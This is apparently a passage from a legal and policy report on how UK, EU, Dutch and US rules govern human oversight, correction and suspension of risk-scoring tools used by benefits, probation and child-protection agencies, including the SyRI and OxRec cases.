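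### What counts as human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules have fully applied since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which includes scoring people.

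A solely automated decision is now usually lawful if the agency tells the person about it and lets them comment, contest it and have a human step in. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. These conditions matter for disability benefits, because an agency can hardly decide a claim without health data.

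The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published as draft guidance in March, says a reviewer must understand the system's limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. These requirements apply to every decision, so checking an occasional sample is not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

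For the hypothetical office, this test depends more on what happens during each review than on the 95% figure. Officials who agree with the score 95% of the time may still be meaningfully involved if they read every file, but they are not if they have no authority to disagree. The office would need records of the reviews to show whether its officials were meaningfully involved.

Under the draft guidance, a computer that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a list of accepted payment cards, may also not be making a decision of its own. This could be a problem when an agency replaces a model with rules. The British tax authority's matching of travel records did far more damage than many risk scores, and knowing that a person wrote the rule would do little to help the affected families.

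Criminal justice bodies have more freedom because their rules cover only decisions with adverse effects and let them omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, someone must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Ministers can define in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change without a new act of parliament.

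### What oversight has to consist of

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and those that assess the risk of reoffending. It is less clear whether a tool that only selects claims for fraud checks counts as high-risk, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention child protection by name.

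Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

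These conditions are sensible, but they concern what reviewers are able to do. An agency could train its staff, put a warning about automation bias on the screen and still not know whether anyone corrects wrong flags. Reviewers often fail to correct them, so the agency should also measure the results of their reviews.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready:

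| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, including some predictions of crime |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as benefits and criminal justice |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

The 2030 deadline could discourage agencies from repairing faulty models. A system in use before December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties before 2030 only if its design changes significantly after December 2027. If retraining counts as a significant change, an agency that retrains its model in 2028 must comply at once, while an agency that leaves a faulty model alone can wait until 2030. The regulation's explanation of this grace period refers to changes in design but does not settle whether new weights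 are enough. Agencies should not lose the extra time because they maintain a model.

The European Union has also made it easier to repair flawed tools. Developers need data on ethnicity or health to test a tool for discrimination, but privacy law restricts the use of this data. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The EU has extended this permission to agencies that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems.

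### Whether OxRec is AI

The AI Act's duties apply only to AI systems, and Dutch experts disagree about whether OxRec, the probation service's reoffending score, is one. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The Dutch Justice Inspectorate concluded that OxRec meets the definition because its developers derived the formula from labelled data, but that Static-99R and two similar tools for assessing sexual offenders do not, because people devised their rules.

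Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find this distinction unconvincing. They accept that OxRec can count as AI without continuing to learn, since the definition says only that a system *may* adapt after it is introduced. Most machine-learning models in use don't keep learning either. The harder question is whether fitting a classical statistical formula counts as inference.

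One argument against counting OxRec as AI under the Act is that people chose its variables and how to combine them, so the computer only estimated their weights. A neural network, by contrast, can learn from the data that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. But naive Bayes, a simple method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and experts generally call it machine learning. Whether people call a method statistics or machine learning depends partly on their discipline and on what they use it for. OxRec is meant to predict what individuals will do, and the Act lists predictions among the outputs of AI.

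The European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this exception covers OxRec, which combines several risk factors in a way no simple rule of thumb could match. But the guidelines are not binding, and the researchers also consider defensible a narrower definition that might exclude both OxRec and simple machine-learning models.

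The Inspectorate's reason for excluding the other tools is also disputable. Static-99R is based on statistical research too, and the exception for rules written by people seems to have been meant for tasks like sorting a customer database. If the broad definition is right, these tools may therefore also count as AI. Tools that staff fill in on paper would not, because the Act covers only machine-based systems.

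A broad reading could extend the Act to everyday statistical methods in education, finance and medicine, but a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's freedom, even though the Act names the prediction of reoffending as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice to the CJEU. For criminal justice, the broad reading makes more sense, because many tools in this field are classical formulas and a narrow reading would leave much of the high-risk category empty. OxRec's worst fault, two swapped formulas, could also have occurred in any software.

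If OxRec is classified as an AI system, using it without a final human assessment could fall under the existing ban on certain crime predictions.

### When an agency has to correct or suspend a tool

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a developer that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Under Article 26, an agency that uses the system must inform the developer and the supervisory authority and suspend the system if the agency has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable. An agency that builds its own tool has both duties.

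These duties start on the same postponed dates as the oversight requirements. If they had applied to OxRec in July 2025, when the Inspectorate told the probation service about the errors, the service would have had a much weaker case for using the tool until February 2026. It argued that a suspension would disrupt its work, but Article 26 makes no exception for that. The service could still have disputed whether the errors created an unacceptable risk, and the Act sets no error rate for deciding this.

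The United States gives its federal agencies a more direct instruction. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees them, issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that could not meet these requirements had to stop using the system.

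Under the memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. To use the first ground, the officer must compare the risk with and without the requirement, a comparison that is rare in these rules. The second ground is easier to abuse, because an agency that depends on a tool can nearly always say that stopping would obstruct its work. The memorandum does not bind the states and counties that run most American child protection and probation services, including those in Allegheny County and Colorado.

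### When courts have stopped a system

The best-known European case concerns SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

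The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the court could check how it worked. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas. It did not decide whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under Article 22.

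The judgment did not depend on a finding that SyRI was often wrong or that caseworkers would do better. The state could have retrained the model without meeting the court's objection. A new law that required more openness and independent checks might have met it, so the judgment did not rule out risk scores in general.

A newer CJEU ruling makes secrecy harder to defend, but it does not stop the use of any system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The same right of access applies to an agency whose scoring falls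 under Article 22.

### What the law leaves to the agency

None of these rules requires a tool to outperform caseworkers by a minimum margin. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, a court might have objected to the original tool's unequal errors. But the office withdrew the retrained tool only because it did not beat caseworkers by the margin the office itself had set, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would have required that withdrawal.

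Legal pressure can favour withdrawing a tool, because withdrawal is often the quickest way to end a dispute. When Sweden's benefits agency stopped using its risk model, the data protection authority closed its inspection. The authority's lawyer, Måns Lysén, told Computer Weekly that any risks with the system had ceased. This was true of the model, but the authority had not examined whether the checks that replaced it were fairer.

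The rules on automated decisions and AI stop applying when caseworkers select people without a score. Discrimination law still covers the caseworkers' decisions, and a claimant can appeal against them. But the AI Act does not require an agency to test whether its caseworkers' error rates differ between groups before they start, or to suspend a caseworker-only process when such differences are found.
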